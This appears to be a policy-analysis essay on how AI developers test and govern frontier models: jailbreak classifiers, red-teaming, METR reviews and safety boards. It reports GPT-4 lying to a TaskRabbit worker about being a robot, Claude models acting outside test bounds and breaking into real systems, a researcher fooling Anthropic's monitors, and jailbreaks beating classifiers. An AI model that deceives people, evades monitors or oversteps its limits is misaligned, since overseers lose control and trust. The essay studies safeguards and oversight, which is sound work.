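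OpenAI also built a two-stage filter in 2025. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first checks whether the content is about biology, and if it is, a second classifier that uses more compute examines it. Anthropic's first stage checks for signs of a jailbreak instead. OpenAI's approach presumably sends more innocent biology questions to the second stage, but users may also find it harder to hide the subject of a request than to hide a jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues did not test the two designs against each other, so their results don't show which works better.

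### Robustness, refusals and cost

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody had gotten it to answer all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version refused more than 95% of simulated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and used 23.7% more compute.

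In a public challenge on chemical weapons, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions, and four of them did so on all eight. Anthropic estimated that these four needed 50 hours on average and at least 33.

In their 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs by paying people to try to get past them and obtain answers to eight questions about weapons. They counted an attack as a serious break if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

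| Design | Added computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious breaks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and reply | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

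The reduction in computation is the clearest result. The drop in refusals is smaller than it looks, because Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for a different system. In their own comparison, the older design's rate was only 0.073%, and two of the designs without a probe had lower rates than the final one.

The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. Testers found one serious break in 198,000 attempts, compared with about 3.7 expected at the older design's rate. If breaks occur independently, testers would still find one or none about one time in nine at that rate. The company had also changed the questions and the payments between some of the tests.

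Most users never ask about advanced biology, so an average over all traffic is also a poor measure of how the filter affects those who do. In the 2025 retraining test, the classifier wrongly flagged 17.9% of a set of graduate-level biology questions before retraining and 21.5% afterwards. A biologist's questions could therefore be wrongly flagged far more often than the average suggests.

Attacks that get past the safeguards often make the model less useful. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but 49% and 32.3% under two attacks. Anthropic also ran a trial in which 24 people with a scientific education but no biology experience planned how to obtain an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a guarded model with a jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet-only group, and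 the group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both. The groups were very small, and Anthropic warned against assuming that every jailbreak would weaken a model this much.

Some newer results favour attackers. Cunningham and colleagues disclosed that experts outside the bounty programme, using substantial effort and automated tools, had found universal jailbreaks for the design that uses both a small and a larger classifier. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it had built an automated attacker and compared it with the best human entries from its bounties on biological weapons. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the automated attacker won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

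Hours of human effort are therefore a poor guide to how long a classifier would withstand someone with equally good automated tools. Anthropic can use the same tools to find weaknesses first, but it says in the roadmap that it cannot assure any particular level of effectiveness against future attackers. It does promise to keep its safeguards at least as robust as the first classifiers.

People try to misuse the models. In September 2026 WDBO reported that Anthropic had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons and had put stronger biology safeguards on its latest models. A list of blocked attempts cannot show how many others succeeded.

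From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where it collects human feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people, all vetted by outside vendors, used those platforms.

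When Anthropic discovered this, it used a model to search every message people had sent. The model marked 1,197 conversations as high-risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from planned attack exercises. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real risk, but that it now seemed more likely that there were other gaps it did not know about.

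### The policy's part in building the filters

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea of scaling policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. In February 2026 he wrote that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks as they are without something much like its scaling policy. One of his reasons was that researchers had worked on the classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to do so.

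Karnofsky's other reason was coordination between departments with different managers and priorities. Engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff had to handle complaints about wrongly blocked requests and decide who deserved an exemption. Partners that offered Claude on their own platforms had to run the same filters. Karnofsky argued that the policy gave all these groups a clear common goal, and that the Responsible Scaling Officer could hold them to it. Without that, he thought, some teams would have cared about jailbreaks and others would not, leaving protection weak.

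A footnote from January 2025 supports part of this account. In it, Sharma and colleagues wrote that they had done their research as part of Anthropic's commitments under the policy. In its roadmap, Anthropic similarly describes the policy as having been an effective "forcing function" for the ASL-3 protections. All of this testimony comes from inside the company, and Karnofsky led the rewriting of the policy he was assessing. But he also said he was quite unsure whether this robustness had been worth all the energy and priority it received, which suggests he was not merely defending the policy.

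The missing filters on the feedback platforms are evidence against the coordination argument. The gap began in the month Anthropic first applied ASL-3 and was still there when Karnofsky wrote. The policy may well have brought departments together on the main products, but for eleven months it did not do so on the feedback platforms.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, doubted that Anthropic had achieved much robustness. He estimated that people could jailbreak almost any model with about ten hours of work, a tiny fraction of the time needed to build a biological weapon. He thought it at least 75% likely that jailbreaking would remain at most a moderate obstacle. He added that he had spent only about five hours on the question and might be wrong.

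Another commenter replied that Habryka's example involved a chemical weapon, which the ASL-3 filters did not cover at the time. Someone involved in that attack confirmed this and said that the team had later got past the biological filters too, after around 40 hours of work. The team reported the flaw, and Anthropic fixed it.

Forty hours is close to what Anthropic found in its own tests, so the two sides disagree less about the numbers than about what they imply. A week's work would hardly deter a skilled group already prepared to spend months on a weapon. But Anthropic worries most about novices. Its testers were skilled, and in the public challenge they received feedback on whether their answers were right, which a real attacker would lack. Each failed attempt also gives the company another chance to detect the attacker. Habryka accepted that nobody had published a universal jailbreak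 that was easy to develop. The filters probably stop most casual and unskilled attackers but not capable, patient ones. If so, Karnofsky is likely right that the policy made Anthropic work harder on jailbreaks, but that work could still reduce risk only modestly.

### Old controls and a stronger filter

Developers still set rules, monitor use and close accounts much as OpenAI did in 2020. OpenAI had stopped approving each application before any scaling policy existed, but approval has since returned for a few sensitive uses.

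In 2022 OpenAI gave its customers a free tool to detect hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. By 2025 Anthropic was running its own filters against biological weapons, and OpenAI had also added a filter for biology. Anthropic paid people to try to break its filters, and accepted that running them raised costs and led to more refusals.

Anthropic also formalized the practice in a policy that specifies when a model needs the stronger safeguards. If new evidence seriously weakens the case for them, the Responsible Scaling Officer must investigate and act within 30 days. Anthropic still has considerable discretion, since it decided what "robust" would mean.

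## Testing by outside experts before release

Anthropic's 2025 rewards for breaking its biology filters covered one safeguard, but developers had been asking outside experts to attack whole models since at least 2022. That year, OpenAI recruited specialists to test its image generator, DALL-E 2, before opening it to the public. The GPT-4 system card cites that work as an earlier case of outside experts attacking a model in their own fields. The GPT-4 exercise that followed is the best-documented one from before the first scaling policy, partly because testers later described it to journalists.

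### How outsiders tested GPT-4

OpenAI chose more than 50 testers for their research or work experience. They included experts in weapons, security, disinformation, fairness, economics, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI guessed where the risks were highest, had the testers probe those areas, added protections and then had the testers try again. The testers used early versions of the model with few protections, and later versions with protections that OpenAI was still developing.

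Murgia reported in *OpenAI's red team* (2023), an article for the *Financial Times*, that each tester spent between 10 and 40 hours with GPT-4 over several months. Murgia spoke to more than a dozen of them, most of whom had earned about $100 an hour. At 10 to 40 hours each, 50 testers would have spent between 500 and 2,000 hours in total. People later spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a single prototype of Anthropic's filters, so the GPT-4 exercise was broad but not very deep.

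OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of testers probably influenced what they found. Most of the testers had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and OpenAI thought its way of recruiting them favoured risks that academics and AI companies already worried about. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi and the only African tester, told Murgia that GPT-4 could give prejudiced answers about particular groups. Roya Pakzad, who studies technology and human rights, tested the model in English and Farsi and found that it invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi.

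In the areas where misuse could do the most harm, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was useful but unreliable.

| Area | What testers got from GPT-4 | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | Public but hard-to-find information, arranged so that a non-expert could follow it | Vague or wrong answers, especially to requests for many steps |
| Hacking | Explanations of flaws in short programs, and realistic phishing emails | Poor results when asked to turn a flaw into an attack |
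| Propaganda | Text that could rival a human propagandist's in many areas, especially with a human editor | Invented facts |

The public accounts of the chemistry tests are hard to reconcile. Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, connected GPT-4 to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers. He told Murgia that the model suggested a compound that could act as a chemical weapon and found a place to make it. Murgia calls the compound an entirely new nerve agent, but OpenAI wrote that testers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances. The tools White added may explain the difference, or OpenAI may have used "biochemical" in a narrow sense.

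OpenAI described a similar test that started from a harmless leukaemia drug. A tester used GPT-4, with tools for searching papers and checking suppliers, to find alternative chemicals for sale, and then ordered one. The supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the tester's home. OpenAI could not tell whether the supplier had made a mistake or knew that the tester worked at a university.

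Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations spent about 10 hours testing GPT-4, mostly on a version without safeguards. She told Murgia she had not expected such detailed instructions when she asked about cyberattacks on military systems. But in Gaulkin's *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do...* (2023), she said the model had not scared her and was "just another tool" for people who already meant harm. Both impressions are plausible, since detailed instructions may add little to what a determined attacker can already find.

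### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse more kinds of harmful requests, and the training data included prompts that testers had written. It also built new classifiers to detect misuse. Kahn and other security testers told Murgia that the model's answers became considerably safer over the months of testing, and many testers thought that OpenAI had been rigorous.

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content. Because this figure compares two models, it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the outside testers. Some weaknesses remained at launch. For example, users could get around GPT-4's training by writing hostile instructions in the system message, the text that sets how a model should behave.

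OpenAI had no obligation to act on what outsiders told it. The company also asked expert forecasters how launching GPT-4 might affect competition between AI developers. They predicted that either delaying the launch by a further six months or announcing it more quietly would reduce the pressure to race. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work and did not take the additional time.

John Burden, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Cambridge, told Gaulkin that he had not seen another developer describe such tests of a real system in this detail. He also warned that internal testing puts organisations under pressure to hide bad results. The outside testers only partly reduced this problem, because OpenAI chose them and decided which of their findings to publish.

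### The Alignment Research Center's test

While most testers examined whether GPT-4 would help a person do harm, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) asked whether the model could escape human control on its own. ARC wanted to know whether a program built on GPT-4 could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself harder to shut down if it ran on a rented server and had a small amount of money and an account for using a language model.

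To find out, ARC put GPT-4 in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and hand parts of a job to copies of itself. ARC then tested the program on tasks it might need to complete, including tricking a particular person with a phishing attack, installing a language model on a new server, hiding traces of its activity, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs.

In the best-known task, the model asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. When prompted to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker sent the answer.

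According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), ARC's fuller account shows that humans heavily guided GPT-4 in this episode, although media reports said the model hired a human and invented a cover story by itself. The episode is good evidence that GPT-4 could produce a convincing lie when a task called for one, but weak evidence that it could have planned and carried out the scheme alone.

ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources, but it could not fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task) and never tested the final version. That version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, and both improvements were relevant to the weaknesses ARC had found. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test and fine-tune the final version before anyone could reliably judge the risk, but it launched GPT-4 without waiting for those tests.

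ARC also tested Anthropic's Claude. In *More information about the dangerous capability evaluations we did with GPT-4 and Claude*, dated 17 March 2023 on METR's website, Barnes described ARC as a third-party evaluator working with both companies. Barnes wrote that current systems were not capable enough to pose very large risks but that this could change quickly. ARC later concluded that casual users of the versions it had tested were highly unlikely to get a model to survive and spread by itself. But it also found that fine-tuning could significantly improve a model's performance on such tasks even when the developer had other aims, which made ARC's lack of access to the final GPT-4 a more serious gap.

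### From the test to the policy

A small project inside ARC ran these tests. Beth Barnes led it, with advice from ARC's head, Paul Christiano, and from Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic. The project became METR, the organisation that proposed scaling policies in September 2023.

METR was already considering standards for AI developers when it was only a project within ARC. It suggested on an early home page that such standards might keep companies from carelessly pursuing dangerous models, though it was not yet sure whether it would set any. Outside testing for dangerous abilities and the scaling policy therefore share an origin.

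### Tests on a schedule

ARC's work on GPT-4 was a preliminary exercise before one launch, while the later frameworks called for repeated tests during a model's development. Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. OpenAI's first framework called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Each company linked its tests to capability thresholds, so a bad result could now require stronger safeguards or a pause.

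The frameworks let developers run most of these tests themselves, but outside red-teaming continued. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes work with more than 100 external testers in 2024, about twice as many as for GPT-4, and a separate evaluation under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI let testers explore early versions of the model freely to find new risks, then built structured measurements of those risks that it could repeat on later versions without bringing the testers back each time.

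Developers also began to measure more carefully how much a model helps people. GPT-4's testers had picked a set of questions and tried to answer them with the model and with ordinary search engines. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 sometimes saved several hours without making the answers less accurate. But Gaulkin noted that nobody had rigorously compared how fast it was with how fast other methods were.

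A controlled trial gives a model to some people and not to others, then compares how well they do. Researchers call the difference "uplift". In Anthropic's small 2025 trial on obtaining a virus, some participants had only the internet, so Anthropic could estimate what the model added to information that people could already find. The trial tested written plans, and writing a good plan is much easier than carrying it out. It was still better evidence than a few experts' impressions of how much time the model had saved them.

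Such trials have influenced what Anthropic does. In October 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a critic that "concerning results in bio uplift trials" were one reason for the company's strong biological safeguards. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his reply. Outsiders cannot tell from that phrase how large the uplift was.

Tests of self-copying also became larger. The UK's AI Security Institute developed RepliBench, which has 86 tasks in 20 groups, such as passing identity checks and obtaining computing power. TakeOverBench's *RepliBench* page listed a score of 68% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but had gone 13 months without an update. The score covers separate skills, and a model with most of them might still fail to combine them.

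Regular testing also becomes less informative once models score too high for the tests to show how much a new model improves on the last one. By August 2026, Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether its models could automate research had saturated in this way, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's guide to the company's report. Anthropic still rated the risk low, but with noticeably less conviction, in the blogger's view.

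### Government testers

None of the official bodies that now test frontier models existed when OpenAI prepared GPT-4. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. The United States set up its own institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the American institute access to major new models before and after release. Both institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it that October.

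The UK institute has also tested models without the safeguards that ordinary users encounter. In 2026 it gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute left internet access on, as it normally did at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer allows internet access by default.

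A private testing partner of Anthropic's built exercises in which Claude was supposed to have no internet connection, but a configuration error gave it one, and Claude models broke into real systems in four incidents. Anthropic found three after searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in August 2026, when it was assembling transcripts to share with METR and came across a set that its first search had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

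These incidents show that outside testing has risks. A realistic test of a powerful model can cause the harm it is meant to detect, and outside testers may make mistakes in setting it up. But the fourth incident came to light only because Anthropic was preparing to show its records to an outsider, which is a good argument for giving outsiders access to records as well as models.

### From months to days

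In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups for safety testing from months to days. The report drew on eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that some evaluators had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and quotes a current tester who thought the company should be growing more cautious.

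OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the newly updated Preparedness Framework. That was a weak answer, since a framework can require a test without giving testers enough time to do it well. A former employee told Obsolete that even inside OpenAI it was hard to tell what the company had promised and whether it had followed through.

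The contrast between six months and a few days is somewhat misleading because OpenAI's six months on GPT-4 covered all its safety research, risk assessment and model improvements. Each outside tester worked for only 10 to 40 hours, which could fit into a week. Automated tests can also save time without making the results worse.

But a week leaves little time to fix a problem and have experts try again, which OpenAI had done repeatedly with GPT-4. It is also too short for much of the slower work, such as fine-tuning a model to see what a determined attacker could do with it. Eight sources are reasonably strong evidence that testing became shorter, even though they were anonymous and the other news reports all relied on the same article. It is much less clear what OpenAI failed to find as a result.

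OpenAI continued to use outside testers. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) lists a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. More organisations were testing models by then, but this did not guarantee any of them as much time as the GPT-4 testers had.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has since examined developers' own arguments that their models are safe enough. In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which covers the risk that its models might sabotage people's work or otherwise act against the company's intentions. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues described the report as practice for possible future obligations under Anthropic's scaling policy. METR received redacted and unredacted drafts of it for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

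In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported this claim. METR was more favorable about a report on Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) judged that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

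That spring METR also tested Anthropic's defences directly, as part of a pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the study. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a model trying to escape its monitors, and disabled or fooled them with modest effort. But a real model would have had to plan the attack in writing that Anthropic could also monitor. According to METR, monitors reading the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

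In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those that act against their developer's intentions) from "very low" to "low". In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed this claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Barnes had led the tests of GPT-4.

The outside experts' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But they attributed this mainly to the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. Their agreement is much less reassuring because the main reason for it could stop being true as models improve.

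Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report and could not check its accuracy or completeness against the company's own records. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication, but it did neither. The reviewers made small changes after hearing from the company and kept all their conclusions.

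By then Anthropic had agreed to give METR much more access, but too late for the October review. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team could. It also gave them computers and workspace, and kept no veto over the publication of their risk analysis, according to Kanehiro Akinai (2026) in the Japanese publication Nihon Jiji Shimbun.

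METR used extensive private data for two publications in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Outside evaluation should reveal disagreements like this, because a developer has an interest in finding that its models fall short of a threshold.

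Readers cannot easily check who was right. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could at least disclose the redactions and say that its conclusions depended on the redacted evidence. The new access let METR learn more about Anthropic, but the public still had to trust much of METR's judgement.

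Some people doubt that METR deserves that trust. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can take away any power it has, and that it has too many social ties to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would often be considered unfit to audit a client.

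METR's criticisms of Anthropic are some evidence that these ties have not silenced METR. But Anthropic can still ignore the criticisms or end the arrangement, so they do not refute Gyges's point about power. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so outside evaluators have no clear standard to audit against. Even a completely independent evaluator with full access would have this problem.

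### Verdicts on red-teaming and threshold tests

After the first scaling policies, developers expanded expert red-teaming, mainly by using more testers and involving a wider range of organisations. OpenAI had recruited specialists in weapons, hacking and other fields before any scaling policy existed, and it doubled their number for GPT-4o. Anthropic formalised the practice by making it a condition for deploying an ASL-3 model. At OpenAI, the time available for testing probably fell.

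Before the scaling policies, ARC tested GPT-4 for an ability that could lead to catastrophe, but OpenAI had not said what it would do if the model had it. The policies formalized testing against capability thresholds by setting a schedule for the tests and stating in writing how the developer would respond to dangerous results. GPT-4's testers had also informally compared the model with search engines, and controlled trials later extended those comparisons.

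METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the strongest candidate for a new practice. ARC examined what GPT-4 could do, but METR also judges whether a developer's overall case for safety is sound, and no comparable review is publicly known from before September 2023. Anthropic said it began the reports as practice for its scaling policy, so this is also one of the clearer cases of a policy leading to a new activity.

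## Internal review boards and who could stop a release

Outside testers could tell a developer what a model might do, but people inside the company decided whether to release it. Before September 2023, Google, DeepMind and Microsoft each had a body that reviewed AI work for possible harm, and Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint body that reviewed new models. The scaling policies gave similar work to named officers, advisory groups and committees of directors.

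### Four bodies from before the policies

Google began its reviews after it published its AI Principles in June 2018. Employees had protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and the principles included a promise not to build AI for weapons. DeepMind had its own committee because it ran as a separate laboratory until it merged with Google's AI researchers in 2023.

| Body | Members | What triggered a review | Power |
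|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI Principles reviews | Specialists in ethics, human rights, law and other fields, with senior executives for the hardest cases | A project that might conflict with the principles | Approve, change or hold back the project |
| DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee | Staff from research, ethics, safety, security and policy | Projects, papers and collaborations | Weigh risks and benefits, and advise on release |
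| Microsoft's sensitive uses review | The company's Office of Responsible AI, with other experts for hard cases | A use that could affect people's legal position or life chances, injure them, or threaten human rights | Set conditions or turn the work down |
| Deployment Safety Board | People from Microsoft and OpenAI | A new model above an agreed level of capability | Clear the model for release |

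Google and Microsoft both turned down business after such reviews. By December 2018 Google had completed more than 100 reviews and had decided not to offer a general-purpose facial recognition API until it had worked through the policy questions. In 2021 Reuters reported that Google's cloud division had also rejected a financial firm's plan to use AI in deciding whom to lend to. Microsoft refused to supply facial recognition to a California police force that wanted to scan people's faces during traffic stops.

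DeepMind's best-known review was of AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Biologists wanted it for research, but DeepMind also had to consider whether it might help someone design a biological weapon. The company consulted more than 30 outside experts in fields such as biosecurity and human rights. In July 2021 it published the code and a free database of predictions, each with a confidence score so that biologists could see which parts to distrust. By DeepMind's own account, the review influenced how it released AlphaFold but did not lead it to withhold the system.

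Google's reviewers had less success with Bard, the company's chatbot launched in March 2023 to compete with ChatGPT. According to the *New York Times*, two reviewers recommended blocking the release because they thought Bard was not ready. People familiar with the process told the newspaper that the head of their group, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation from the review document and played down the risks. Gennai replied that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead, and that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added further risks to the document.

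Even by Gennai's account, the reviewers could not stop the launch. Google's reviews had worked better on facial recognition and lending, where a refusal meant losing a customer or a minor product. Bard was a response to a competitor that Google's leaders thought might threaten the company's main business.

### What went wrong at the Deployment Safety Board

The Deployment Safety Board most resembled the bodies that the scaling policies later created. Microsoft wrote in October 2023 that it and OpenAI had set up the board's process in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review. If that description is accurate, the two companies were privately using a version of a central idea in the scaling policies two years before Anthropic published its policy. But Microsoft described the process only after the baseline, and the board's record was poor.

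In 2022 Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described the test in an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to a summary of the investigation by the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, OpenAI had advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without the joint board's clearance.

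Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, learned of the test informally after a directors' meeting at which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at the company, told the magazine that the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4, but later confirmed that they had. Madhyamam also reports that Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leadership about the test at the time, so Altman may have had nothing to report at the meeting. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, the episode was still one of the warning signs that led the directors to fire him in November 2023.

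The other failure concerned what Altman told the directors. According to Farrow's account in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, Altman said in late 2022 that a safety panel had approved certain features of GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director who specialised in AI policy, asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones. Toner said in a 2024 podcast, reported by Silicon UK, that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes "on multiple occasions".

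### Testimony in Musk v. Altman

More evidence emerged in spring 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI went to trial. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had said a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who had been the company's general counsel, and his account did not match Altman's. She then made sure that the board reviewed the model (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*).

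Musk's lawyers made a stronger accusation, that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review. They put it to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and their paid expert on non-profit organisations. According to Piedmont Exedra, Schizer replied that directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer assumed that the accusation was true. If Murati was describing the same model, her testimony contradicts the accusation, because she said she had sent the model for review.

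Murati's story is still troubling because the review depended on her questioning what the chief executive had told her and having enough authority to act on the answer. A less senior employee might not have questioned it or been able to act.

Toner's testimony was more favourable to the board itself. She compared making AI models to alchemy and said there was no clear-cut way to test their safety, but that the board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. The praise is faint, but Toner is a critic with little reason to flatter OpenAI, and her account suggests that the board was improving before any scaling policy required it to.

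OpenAI has disputed that safety was the reason for Altman's removal. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board of directors after the firing, cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale. It had rejected the view that "any kind of AI safety concern necessitated Mr. Altman’s replacement", according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024). WilmerHale's finding does not establish whether Microsoft skipped a review or Altman misdescribed one. When The Verge asked Altman why the directors had lost trust in him, he said they would be better placed to answer.

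The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case concerned OpenAI's move away from its original non-profit structure, so the verdict did not settle whether the accounts of the safety board were true.

The Deployment Safety Board failed in India because Microsoft did not ask for its approval, so better tests or stricter standards would not have helped. The directors similarly depended on the chief executive to tell them what the safety board had decided. McCauley testified that the directors "had real doubts" that they could trust what he told them.

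### Who decides under the newer policies

Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model had adequate safeguards and could be released, and they had to inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Jared Kaplan took over as Responsible Scaling Officer that month. He has the seniority to stop a launch, but as an executive and co-founder of the company he is hardly independent of the business.

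Anthropic also promised to give employees a way to report breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously, to protect them from retaliation, and to send complaints about the officer's own conduct to the directors. A formal channel like this could make it less a matter of chance whether such information reaches the people responsible for oversight. At OpenAI, according to the *New Yorker*, McCauley learned about the Indian test only because someone happened to mention it to her.

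At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group began to weigh much of the evidence before a launch. Aleksander Madry, who led the company's preparedness team when the first framework came out, told Bloomberg that the team would report to the group every month, according to The Edge Singapore. The group's advice, like that of Google's Bard reviewers, does not bind the people who want to launch.

In May 2024 OpenAI added a committee of directors, the Safety and Security Committee, which has more formal power. Its first members were Altman, Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, according to Fortune (2024). As chief executive, Altman was helping to supervise his own decisions. After a 90-day review, the committee recommended independent governance, and OpenAI adopted the recommendation that September.

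Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, director of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general, as Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI wrote in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (February 2025) that the committee oversees major releases and "has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved".

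Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until 2024, testified at the trial that she had worried about the directors who joined after Altman's return because they had less safety experience than those they replaced. Kolter's appointment partly addresses that concern, since he is a safety expert. The committee still depends on OpenAI's staff for information about the models.

Google DeepMind mostly assigned its framework to existing committees. Its Responsibility and Safety Council, which Lila Ibrahim and Helen King chaired in 2025, checks research and products against Google's AI Principles, much as the older review committee did. A newer AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from very capable systems. When a model nears a capability threshold, the company draws up a plan to address the risk, which these councils or a similar Google body may review.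 The February 2025 framework did not specify which body would review a given plan, so it is harder to say who could stop a launch at Google DeepMind than at OpenAI or Anthropic.

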